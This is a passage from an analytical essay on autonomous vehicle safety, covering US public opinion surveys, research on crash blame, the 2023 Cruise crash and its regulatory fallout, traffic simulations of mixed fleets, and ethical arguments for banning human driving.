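In these experiments, the researchers told people how safe the car was. Outside the laboratory, people have to judge that for themselves, and most Americans think human drivers are safer. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 adult citizens, 65 percent thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 7 percent thought the driverless car was safer. When the comparison was with a car they drove themselves, 72 percent chose their own driving and 8 percent chose the driverless car. More people expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries (34 percent) than to reduce them (21 percent).

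Public opinion of self-driving cars has hardly improved as the evidence has accumulated, and by some measures it has worsened. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that 58 percent of respondents to an October 2025 Gallup poll thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated cars, up from 47 percent in 2018. The share who chose roads with only driverless cars fell from 18 to 13 percent. Few Americans share the premise, central to the case for limiting human driving, that human drivers are the problem.

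AAA, the American motoring organisation, has for years asked drivers whether they are afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who are afraid jumped from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in the next survey, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. It then fell to 66 percent and then 61 percent, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Trust rose from 9 to 13 percent in the latest of these surveys (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*), but Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* puts it at 15 percent in 2022 and gives a margin of error of 4.4 points, so there may be no trend. Over a longer period, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers had become less comfortable with robotaxis but more comfortable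 with fully automated trains.

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with them than people who have not. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Among those who had taken a ride, 40 percent would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. A larger survey by the TBD National Center found that riders were also about three times as likely as non-riders to feel comfortable walking, cycling or driving near one. Some of this gap must be selection, since nervous people are less likely to book a ride.

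Differences between cities also suggest that familiarity makes people more accepting of self-driving cars. In San Francisco, where driverless taxis have operated longest among the big coastal cities, a *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters found that 42 percent considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings (Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*). In Texas, FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 36 percent of people in Austin thought the cars were safe, compared with 25 percent in Dallas and 22 percent in Houston, where Waymo arrived later. San Francisco and Austin also have many residents who like new technology, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation.

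Mass approval matters less to the business than it would seem from these polls, because a taxi company can prosper even if most people never use it. In the Pew survey, 71 percent of adults said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and only 7 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable. But 7 percent of American adults is about 18 million people, and Waymo has about 4,000 cars. The company does need everyone else to allow its cars on the road, and that is more likely to depend on how they react when something goes wrong.

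### Whom people blame

Much of the research on blame concerns cars in which a human and a machine share the driving. In five studies by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), people read about a car that killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, was in charge, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

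When the second driver wrongly took over and steered into the pedestrian, people mainly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. When the first driver made the mistake and the second failed to correct it, they blamed the human more than the machine. The difference was 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies but only 2.6 points in the last. The last study had a nationally representative sample of 2,000, so the effect, though real, may be small.

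Awad and colleagues' worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly hardly applies to driverless taxis, because they have no human driver to share the blame. People gave the machine 76 points of blame when it was driving alone, 60 when a human was supposed to be supervising it, and 49 when it was supervising the human.

Other researchers disagree about whom people blame when a driver and an automated system share control. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study in which people put more of the blame on the automation and its maker. IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* describes research from Delft University of Technology in which people put more of it on the driver. The scenarios differ in who made the mistake and who had time to correct it, and Awad's studies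 show that such details can change whom people blame.

The findings agree better for cars with no human driver. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people judged crashes with pedestrians and put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous car but a lot on the manufacturer and the government. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues found in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?* that 2,647 participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers when they had no details of the accident. Judges may have a similar bias. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) found in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* that judges rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them.

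None of this shows what people think when a human driver is plainly at fault, the case that matters most for the four-step argument. De Freitas and colleagues tested this case in three experiments, published as *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025). Participants read about accidents in which one vehicle was not at fault, and judged how liable its maker or driver was. They held the maker of a blameless self-driving car more liable than a blameless human driver or the maker of that driver's car. The self-driving car stood out, so people thought more about what it could have done differently. Jalopnik reasoned the same way when it complained that the driverless bus in Las Vegas should have backed away from the vehicle reversing into it.

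This is the best psychological evidence for the third step, because it suggests that the public holds crashes against the machine even when humans start them. It contradicts Awad and colleagues' main result less than it appears to, because they found that people were lenient towards a machine that had made a mistake alongside a human supervisor, while De Freitas and colleagues found that people were harsh towards a machine that was driving alone and had made no mistake.

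Regulators have behaved differently from these participants. Their main actions against Waymo concerned how its own cars drove, such as around school buses and roadworks. Waymo's service continued after the fatal San Francisco crash in which a speeding Tesla hit an empty Waymo.

A company that promotes its self-driving cars as life-saving may face more blame and anger after a crash than one that promotes them as convenient. Shariff and colleagues cite research on "betrayal aversion", the special anger people feel when something meant to protect them does harm. In one experiment, people chose a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working over one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm.

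### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked hard but ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

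The initial impact falls under *b*, the crashes that somebody else starts, but the dragging was the car's own error. Engineers Cruise hired to analyse the crash concluded that an attentive human would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's first public statement described the other driver and the braking but not the dragging. The company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had intended the video to show the dragging and had not mentioned it aloud, and that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus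 them" attitude to regulators.

The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to correct the software. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, ended its funding for robotaxis that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

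The timing suggests that Cruise's conduct mattered at least as much as the crash. California suspended the permits only after learning what the taxi did after it first stopped, and that Cruise had not told the state about it. Right after the crash, by its own account, the state knew only that a human driver had thrown a woman in front of the taxi, which braked and stopped. Both federal penalties were for inaccurate reports. But the software fault would have required a recall even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first day, and California might have suspended the permits anyway.

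Cruise was also unpopular before the crash. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs) (2023)*, published the month before, studied public comments on Cruise and Waymo in San Francisco. Many of the comments were about accountability. One person pointed out that robotaxi fleets "cannot be cited for traffic violations", and another that at least a drunk driver faces criminal charges. Nationally, AAA's surveys showed little change in fear after the crash. It had peaked at 68 percent before the crash and was 66 percent in the next survey.

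Removing human drivers would have prevented this crash, because the woman would not have landed in front of the taxi. But it would not have fixed software that could drive off with a person under the car, or made the company more candid. Waymo's service survived the loss of trust in its largest rival and has since grown to more than a dozen metropolitan areas, so the public and regulators did not reject every driverless car over one company's conduct.

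### Where the law sets the bar

Governments have mostly avoided giving *k* a number. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving recommended in 2017 that the cars be demonstrably safer than human drivers, but did not say by how much. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, against which the authorities will judge the cars. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads safer overall than they would be without the cars. In summer 2025, the government began asking for evidence on what the statement should contain.

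A careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, and harder to check, because crash records don't show which drivers are careful. The always-attentive driver model that Waymo used in simulation comes close to the British test, but a company or a regulator has to decide how such a driver would behave. The Act does not require that a car never crash, so a car could meet the standard even if human drivers kept running into it.

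American road safety officials want a less demanding safety standard than the public seems to want. After the IIHS study appeared, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state highway safety offices, complained that people had expected the cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he argues that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", as it was for seat belts and airbags.

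Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* uses the same study to argue that human drivers set too low a bar for safety. It cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. It also points out that crash counts miss the harm self-driving cars do when they block ambulances, park in bike lanes or add to traffic while empty.

Adkins has the better argument on whether to allow self-driving cars, because humans would otherwise drive most of the trips they replace. Streetsblog USA has a stronger case about where a city should spend its money. A tenfold cut in deaths would be a reasonable long-term target for self-driving cars, and Waymo's 95 percent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths suggests that it may be achievable.

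### Local opposition

Whether self-driving cars are allowed to operate depends on politics as well as safety, and many people do not want them nearby. In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 51 percent opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town, 31 percent supported them, and 71 percent wanted more regulation. In Texas, at least 80 percent of those polled in each of the three cities wanted companies to report every collision to the government, and more than 70 percent supported mandatory fines (FOX 4).

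Such rules would address some of the complaints about accountability. California has a partial version, a law in force since July 2026 that lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. The state has also refused to allow some services that customers want, such as rides for unaccompanied minors.

Some objections concern jobs rather than crashes. Mass Transit reports that unions representing ride-hail drivers do much of the lobbying for tighter limits on Waymo and its competitors. In the San Francisco poll, self-described progressives were the most sceptical group, with 30 percent against the cars and 25 percent in favour, while moderates favoured them by 54 percent to 10. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59 percent of people chose job losses, the same share as chose technical malfunctions. In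 a University of California San Diego study described by KPBS (2026), about 85 percent of 4,631 Americans expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs. They were surveyed in 2021, before most Americans had a driverless taxi nearby.

A city could therefore reject self-driving cars even if they never crashed. Taking human drivers off the road would not win over people who object because they want to protect jobs, since many of those drivers drive for work.

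## How risk changes as the share of self-driving cars grows

No city yet has enough self-driving cars to show what happens to crashes as these cars replace human drivers, so researchers have to estimate the effect with arithmetic and computer simulations of traffic.

### Who meets whom

Suppose that a share *p* of cars is self-driving and that cars meet at random. When two cars meet, the chance that humans are driving both is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that both are self-driving is *p*². The chance of a mixed encounter, with one of each, is 2*p*(1 − *p*), with the 2 because either car could be the self-driving one.

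| Share of self-driving cars | Human–human | Mixed | Machine–machine | Crash rate (all-human traffic = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 87 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 44 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 15 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 |

Mixed encounters are most common when half the cars are self-driving, because the two shares, *p* and 1 − *p*, always add up to one, and their product is largest when they are equal.

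The last column gives each kind of encounter a risk based on Waymo's crash record. A human–human encounter is assigned a risk of 1. A mixed encounter then has a risk of about 0.32, because Waymo's cars meet almost only human drivers and have 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. For two self-driving cars, the bound computed earlier from crash records suggests a cautious figure of 0.10. The crash rate is then (1 − *p*)² + 0.32 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.10 × *p*². This estimate is rough because Waymo's record also includes crashes with pedestrians and crashes with no other road user, and other companies' cars may be worse.

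On these figures, replacing the first tenth of human drivers prevents 13 of every 100 crashes. When only a tenth of the human drivers remain, 85 of the original 100 crashes have been prevented. Replacing those last drivers prevents about five more, a third of the 15 that are left.

The same formula can be used to test the claim that crashes might rise at first. At very low shares, adding self-driving cars mainly turns human–human encounters into mixed ones, so crashes rise only if mixed encounters are riskier than human–human ones. If they were 20 percent riskier and the share kept growing, crashes would peak about 3 percent above the starting level, at a share of about 15 percent, and return to that level at about 31 percent.

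### How simulations measure safety

A traffic simulator moves thousands of cars through a model of a road network, in steps of a fraction of a second. A formula called a car-following model takes the place of each human driver. Many studies use the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration to

*A* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s\**/*s*)²], where *s\** = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*AB*)).

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ is the driver's desired speed, *s* is the gap to the car ahead and *s\** is the driver's desired gap. The desired gap depends on the gap at a standstill (*s*₀), the preferred time gap (*T*) and how fast the car is closing on the one ahead (Δ*v*). *A* is the maximum acceleration, *B* is comfortable braking, and δ sets how acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed. On an empty road the car speeds up to *v*₀, and it brakes when the gap is shorter than the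 driver wants.

A simulated driver who follows this formula never looks away from the car ahead and hardly ever runs into it, so researchers count near-misses, known as conflicts, instead of crashes. The usual measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The Surrogate Safety Assessment Model, a program from the US Federal Highway Administration, searches the simulated paths for conflicts. By default, it counts one when the time to collision is 1.5 seconds or less and the second vehicle reaches a spot within five seconds of the first one leaving it.

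*Network-wide safety impacts of dedicated lanes for connected and autonomous vehicles* (Sha, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains how the European Union's LEVITATE project, which forecast the effects of self-driving cars on cities, estimated crashes from conflicts, or near-misses. The method assumes that a conflict becomes a crash if somebody reacts too late, and estimates how often that happens from how close the conflicts came to being crashes. The expected number of crashes is *n* × 2^(−*k*), where *n* is the number of conflicts and *k* is larger when few of them were very close. With 1,000 conflicts, a *k* of 5 gives about 31 crashes and a *k* of 10 gives about one. The method needs no crash data, so it can be used while self-driving cars are still rare, but a small error in *k* changes the estimate a lot.

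The number of conflicts also depends on the threshold for counting them. Self-driving cars in the simulation can follow each other closely, and the program would count many of these safe gaps as conflicts if it used the same threshold as for human drivers. The LEVITATE team therefore lowered the threshold from 1.5 seconds for human drivers to 1.0 second for a cautious first generation of self-driving cars and 0.5 seconds for a more capable second generation. This is reasonable if the cars react faster, but it means that part of the measured difference comes from the thresholds themselves. For example, an approach with 0.8 seconds to spare counts as a conflict for a human driver but not for a second-generation car.

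### What the simulations found

The LEVITATE project simulated traffic in parts of Manchester, Leicester and Athens. The Manchester model covers 13 square kilometres in the evening rush hour, with about 23,000 car trips, and the team ran each mix of vehicles ten times. Weijermars, de Zwart and colleagues report in *Road safety related impacts within the Levitate project* that conflicts per kilometre fell by almost 90 percent in all three networks when every car was self-driving. Estimated crash rates fell by 87 percent in Manchester, 92 percent in Leicester and 68 percent in Athens. Waymo's cars have already achieved comparable reductions while driving among humans, so the simulations give no reason to expect a huge further gain from removing human drivers.

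The team left vans and lorries out of these numbers because they caused an implausibly large share of the conflicts. An earlier paper from the project, Chaudhry, Sha and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating the network-level road safety impacts of connected and automated vehicles*, had found clear improvements for fleets of cars alone but complications when freight and buses were added. The team also removed every conflict with a time to collision of 0.1 seconds or less. Many of these were at zero, which would mean a crash, but Sha and colleagues attribute them to software faults, such as a car that cannot finish changing lanes in a jam. They are probably right, but it is uncomfortable for a safety study to exclude the events that look most like crashes.

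The simulations contained no pedestrians or cyclists. Weijermars and colleagues assumed that human drivers cause 70 percent of the collisions between cars and these road users, that self-driving cars would prevent all of those, and that the rest would happen at lower speeds. On these assumptions, there would be 91 percent fewer deaths in such collisions. They call the results a rough estimate and say that nobody can validate them without real-world data. Some harm would remain in any case, since more than half of serious road injuries in the Netherlands come from bicycle crashes that involve no motor vehicle, according to the project's policy report, LEVITATE (2022).

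*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025) simulated one large junction with signals run by a learning algorithm, and counted safety violations based on time to collision. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) simulated nearly 7,900 vehicles in a network of 14 junctions, and counted how many collided.

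| Share of self-driving cars | Violations at one junction (Sekar and Nezamoddini) | Vehicles in a collision, baseline network (Fan) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,540 | not tested |
| 20% | 5,025 (−9%) | 6.9% |
| 40% | 4,817 (−13%) | 4.4% |
| 60% | 4,931 (−11%) | 3.9% |
| 80% | 4,990 (−10%) | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5,417 (−2%) | not tested |

At the single junction, most of the improvement came early, and it had nearly vanished once every car was self-driving. Sekar and Nezamoddini suggest that the cars coordinated too much, but they ran each share only 20 times, and the count varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 800 to 1,600, so even the 13 percent fall could be due to chance. The self-driving cars also followed at a time gap of 0.8 seconds, compared with 1.5 for humans, which may have produced more short times to collision without more danger. The study is therefore weak evidence for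 an ideal share of 40 or 60 percent.

Fan found a steadier decline in collisions, and a lower rate still when self-driving cars decided who went first at junctions without signals. With 12 of the 14 junctions run this way, the share of vehicles in a collision fell from 1.6 percent to 0.6 percent as the share of self-driving cars rose from 20 to 80 percent. But the simulated rates are much higher than real ones. Each run lasted less than 17 minutes. Even if every vehicle had driven ten miles in that time, a collision rate of 6.9 percent would be well over a thousand times that of real human drivers. The simulation can help compare junction designs, but it cannot predict how many people will crash.

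### Could crashes rise at low shares?

Crash rates did rise in some of LEVITATE's networks while few cars were self-driving, which the project attributes to the different driving styles of humans and machines. The clearest case was a scenario in which high parking charges led empty cars to drive around until their owners needed them, adding to congestion. Crash rates in that scenario rose when 20 to 40 percent of cars were self-driving. CORDIS's *Societal Level Impacts of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the European Commission's summary of the project, says that early mixed fleets slightly reduce collisions in some cases and increase them in others. Sha and colleagues cite two earlier simulation studies that also found slightly more conflicts when less than 40 percent of cars were self-driving.

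But in LEVITATE the quality of the cars changed along with their share. At 20 and 40 percent, every self-driving car was first-generation, which the team had deliberately made less capable than a human driver. These cars reacted in 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.8 for human drivers, and waited longer before joining traffic. Second-generation cars, which reacted in 0.4 seconds, appeared only when the self-driving share reached 60 percent. The simulations therefore cannot separate the effect of a low share from the effect of less capable cars.

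Waymo's record is better evidence on this point, because its cars mostly encounter human drivers, and these encounters are much safer than those between two human drivers. Even rear-end crashes, which should become more common when driving styles clash, do not seem to have increased. An early rise in risk is therefore unlikely if self-driving cars drive as well as Waymo's, but quite possible if they drive as timidly as LEVITATE's first generation. However, Waymo's record may omit crashes that its cars cause indirectly, such as when a stalled Waymo leads two human drivers to hit each other but not the Waymo. Such crashes could become more common as the fleet grows, especially if many cars drive around empty.

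### The order of the cars

The encounter arithmetic assumes that self-driving and human-driven cars mix at random, but in real traffic they do not. Robotaxis, for example, gather in city centres and at airports. If half of all cars were self-driving, random mixing would mean that about half of the pairs formed by a car and the one it follows were mixed, with one self-driving car and one human-driven car. Nearly all pairs would be mixed if the two kinds alternated, and hardly any would be if they drove in separate groups.

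*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) tested how much this order matters. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to recorded journeys for all four combinations of human-driven and automated cars as leader and follower. Whether the follower was automated mattered more than whether the leader was. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), automated followers left longer gaps than human drivers did, so fewer cars got through. At 20 and 30 metres per second, they left shorter gaps and more cars got through.

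Automated followers also tended to amplify disturbances. When the lead car slows a little, the car behind may slow slightly more, and the effect can build up along a line of cars. Disturbances grew most in lines where many automated cars followed one another. At 10 metres per second, a disturbance could grow about 3.5 times along a line of 100 vehicles in the worst 5 percent of cases, but at 30 metres per second it barely grew. Mixing in human drivers partly prevented this build-up.

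Stop-and-go waves give drivers more chances to run into the car ahead, so grouping self-driving cars could add some crash risk even as it reduces encounters between self-driving and human-driven cars. But Lyu and colleagues measured only flow and stability, and their model does not include crashes or lane changes.

### Drivers who never drink or look at a phone

The humans in these simulations vary in speed and preferred gap, but they are always sober and watching the road. Leaving out the most dangerous drivers makes human driving look safer than it is, which understates what a city would gain by replacing it. LEVITATE also assumes that self-driving cars work flawlessly, although real ones can drive into roadworks. That assumption overstates the gain, and nobody knows which error is larger.

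The simulated humans also drive the same way whether 20 or 80 percent of the cars around them are self-driving. Real people do adapt. For example, volunteers in a driving simulator followed the car ahead more closely when they drove beside a lane of automated cars. The simulations are more useful for questions that depend less on lapses and habits, such as how a braking wave spreads. For crash rates, the record of real cars should count for more, even though it covers only traffic with a very low share of self-driving cars.

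### Junctions without traffic lights

One benefit, crossing junctions without traffic lights, requires nearly all human drivers to leave the road. Dresner and Stone (2008), computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed "autonomous intersection management", in which cars reserve space and time in the junction in advance.

An approaching car sends a request by radio to a computer that manages the junction. The computer works out which parts of the junction the car would occupy at each moment. If no other car has reserved them for those times, the computer grants the request. Otherwise, the car slows down and sends another request. Cars from all directions can then pass through gaps between each other without stopping. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes the basic version, in which the first car to request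 a slot gets it, and a new request from the same car cancels its old one. More recent systems, such as *LIDSA* (2026), also take into account each vehicle's intent and priority.

A human driver cannot ask for a slot by radio or reliably hit one timed to a fraction of a second. *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) looks for ways to let human drivers use the system. One solution is to keep traffic lights for them. Each light reserves a whole corridor through the junction while it is green. Self-driving cars can use only the space outside that corridor, but they may go through a red light to do so.

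These corridors use up most of the space the system was meant to share out, and even a few human drivers make them necessary. If ten cars are approaching and 90 percent of all cars are self-driving, the chance that at least one of the ten has a human driver is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If half of all cars are self-driving, the chance is 99.9 percent. Sharon and Stone (2017) report in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* that the original system is little or no better than ordinary signals until at least 90 percent of vehicles are self-driving.

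Their hybrid version provides some of the benefit much sooner. It keeps the signals and adds sensors that detect approaching vehicles. When no vehicle is approaching on a path with a green light, the junction can let a self-driving car waiting at red use that space. In their simulations, this reduced delays for self-driving cars even when they made up only 1 percent of traffic. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles*, extended the method to signals whose timing varies with demand, so that the exact moment a light will change is not known in advance. In their *Technical Report* (2022), they fault most other schemes for ignoring human drivers, relying on simplistic simulations or making no use of existing signals.

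These systems save waiting time, so they support a case for removing human drivers to relieve congestion rather than to prevent crashes. The gain may be modest on open roads. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) estimates that replacing entirely human traffic with entirely automated traffic would raise a road's capacity by about 7.5 percent. In a city, pedestrians would still have to cross the junction, and every crossing would block slots much as a green light for human drivers does.

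## Banning or limiting human driving

Most people who argue for a ban on human driving assume that self-driving cars have already become safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic, and ask why anyone should then keep driving. They don't think the cars need a ban to work. If the four-step argument were right, and the cars could never be acceptably safe among human drivers, this moral case for a ban would have little basis.

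### The moral case

The American law professor Michael Dorf made an early version of the case for a ban in Verdict's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016). He expected driverless cars to arrive in three phases. Companies and regulators would first prepare them for sale, then they would share the road with older cars, and finally they would dominate it. In the last phase, which he put about twenty years away, regulators would have to decide whether people could still drive themselves. His reason for a ban was the number of lives it would save.

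The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard went further in a 2017 paper, which they later sent to Australian transport officials with Monash University's *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2018). They argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are less safe than human drivers. Once the cars are safer for third parties, they argue, human drivers would be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots", and driving should be illegal because it exposes other people to an avoidable risk they didn't agree to.

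Some people expect courts and insurers to push for limits on human driving before legislators do. Someone hurt by a human driver could sue that driver for not using a self-driving system that was less likely to crash. The victim could also sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all, since American courts ask whether a product's usefulness justifies its risks. Insurers would charge less to people who gave up driving, and cars without driver controls would be cheaper to build and rent.

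Sparrow and Howard also consider a much earlier ban, at a point when driverless cars would be safer than today's drivers on a road without human drivers, but not yet in mixed traffic. Banning human driving then could save tens of thousands of lives. This is close to the four-step argument, but they think such a ban is unlikely, partly because it would be hard to establish what such a road would be like. The question has since become less pressing, because Waymo's cars became safer than human drivers without any ban.

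Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll reach the same conclusion by thinking about risk in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020). They use a thought experiment involving a hand grenade to argue that the risks of traffic are not negligible, and that people don't accept such risks without some compensation. In ordinary traffic, the obvious compensation is that everyone gets to travel by car. But a passenger in a self-driving car can travel without imposing as much risk, and gets nothing in return for the extra risk that human drivers impose.

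### Four conditions

Bhargava and Berkey give the most careful version of the argument in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. It rests on the modest principle that if two ways of doing something are equally available, about equally effective and similar in cost, you must not choose the one that puts other people at significantly higher risk of death or injury. They would count even a 5 or 10 percent greater risk as significant.

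They defend the principle by explaining why drunk driving is wrong. A drunk driver could nearly always get home another way with little inconvenience, but chooses to endanger others instead. This explanation requires people to accept a small burden for others' safety. Their principle requires even less, so anyone who accepts the explanation should accept the principle too.

It follows that driving will be wrong once four conditions hold. By late 2026, only the condition about risk comes close.

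| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-driving cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars | No: Waymo offers taxi rides in parts of about 15 metropolitan areas |
| They cost about the same | Not for most people who already own a car |
| They are as useful and reliable | No: they stay within service areas, and Waymo has stopped using freeways |
| They put other people at less risk | Yes for Waymo on city streets; unproven elsewhere |

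Bhargava and Berkey also have Level 5 cars in mind, which no company has built. Their conclusion is conditional, so none of this refutes it. Sparrow and Howard's argument requires only a Level 4 car that can handle cities and paved country roads, but a taxi confined to part of a city doesn't meet that requirement either.

Even after the conditions were met, Bhargava and Berkey would delay a ban on driving because many people could not afford to replace their cars. They would first ban making and selling new human-driven cars for public roads, but allow used ones to be sold for a time. Until the two kinds of car cost the same, governments could offer tax credits for self-driving cars, tax new human-driven cars as they tax cigarettes, or buy back old cars.

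They compare such a ban to compulsory vaccination and think the ban is easier to justify. Vaccination intrudes on the body and carries small risks of its own, whereas riding in a self-driving car only reduces a risk the passenger already faced. They also think the benefits grow with take-up, as they do when a population approaches herd immunity. They cite estimates that self-driving cars would save 1,100 American lives a year at a share of 10 percent, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. On those figures, each additional percentage point saves more lives than the one before.

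Waymo's record suggests instead that the benefit shrinks as more human drivers are replaced. In the previous section's encounter calculation, replacing the first tenth of human drivers prevented 13 of every 100 crashes, and replacing the last tenth prevented about five. The case for removing the last few drivers is therefore weaker than the comparison with herd immunity implies. The rest of the argument still holds, because each person who stops driving reduces the risk to people nearby.

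### Is the extra risk large enough?

Libertarians reply with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. On a common reading, "harm" means a violation of somebody's rights. People have a right not to face significant unnecessary risks, but not to be free of every trivial risk. For example, a jogger who uses the pavement instead of a treadmill might knock somebody over, but hardly anyone thinks jogging outdoors is wrong.

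The libertarian then compares two drivers. One drives around for pleasure when she could have stayed at home and endangered nobody. The other drives himself to work when he could have taken a self-driving car, which would also have put people at some risk. Per mile, the pleasure drive adds more unnecessary risk than the commute. So if the pleasure drive violates nobody's rights, the commute doesn't either.

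The comparison is sound, but Bhargava and Berkey reject its premise because they accept that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already. Few people will agree with them, so the two sides are left with opposite intuitions about driving for pleasure.

*Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) reports that American roads had 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. A ten-mile drive therefore carries about a one in 8.4 million chance that somebody dies. A driver at the usual American alcohol limit is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one, which raises the chance to about one in two million. Drunk driving is a crime nearly everywhere, even though this risk is also tiny.

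Human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. The phrase "drunk robots" is therefore about right as a ratio, but it exaggerates the added risk. If the risk of an ordinary drive is *X*, getting drunk first adds about 3*X*, while driving instead of taking a Waymo adds about 0.8*X*. A libertarian could draw the line between these two added risks and forbid only drunk driving.

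But the law already forbids risks as small as 0.8*X*. By a common rule of thumb in road safety research, the number of fatal crashes rises with the fourth power of speed. Driving at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone would then raise the risk by about 85 percent, since (35/30)⁴ ≈ 1.85. The rule describes the average speed of traffic, not individual drivers, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that the size of the risk alone can't settle whether to ban human driving. A speeding driver can remove the extra risk by slowing down, which adds a minute or two to the trip. Giving up driving could be a much greater loss. And because 0.8*X* is an average, a ban would also apply to careful drivers who add less risk than that.

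### Freedom and the pleasure of driving

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) doubted that safety alone could ever justify making automated driving compulsory. It accepted that introducing the technology might be a moral duty if it prevented enough harm, but said a legal obligation to use fully automated transport would be "ethically questionable" if it reduced people to mere elements of a network. The commission held that autonomy includes the freedom to make unreasonable decisions, and it denied that any ethical rule "always places safety before freedom".

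Some of the commission's examples are weak. It compares a car that refuses to start for a tired driver with a care robot that forces a patient to take medicine, although the patient endangers mainly himself and the driver endangers everyone on the road. On a different question, the same report says that compulsory vaccination is in everyone's interest because it lowers the risk for all, which is nearly Bhargava and Berkey's argument. The commission argues more persuasively that a democratic legislature must decide whether to trade freedom for safety, even if the crash rate is favourable.

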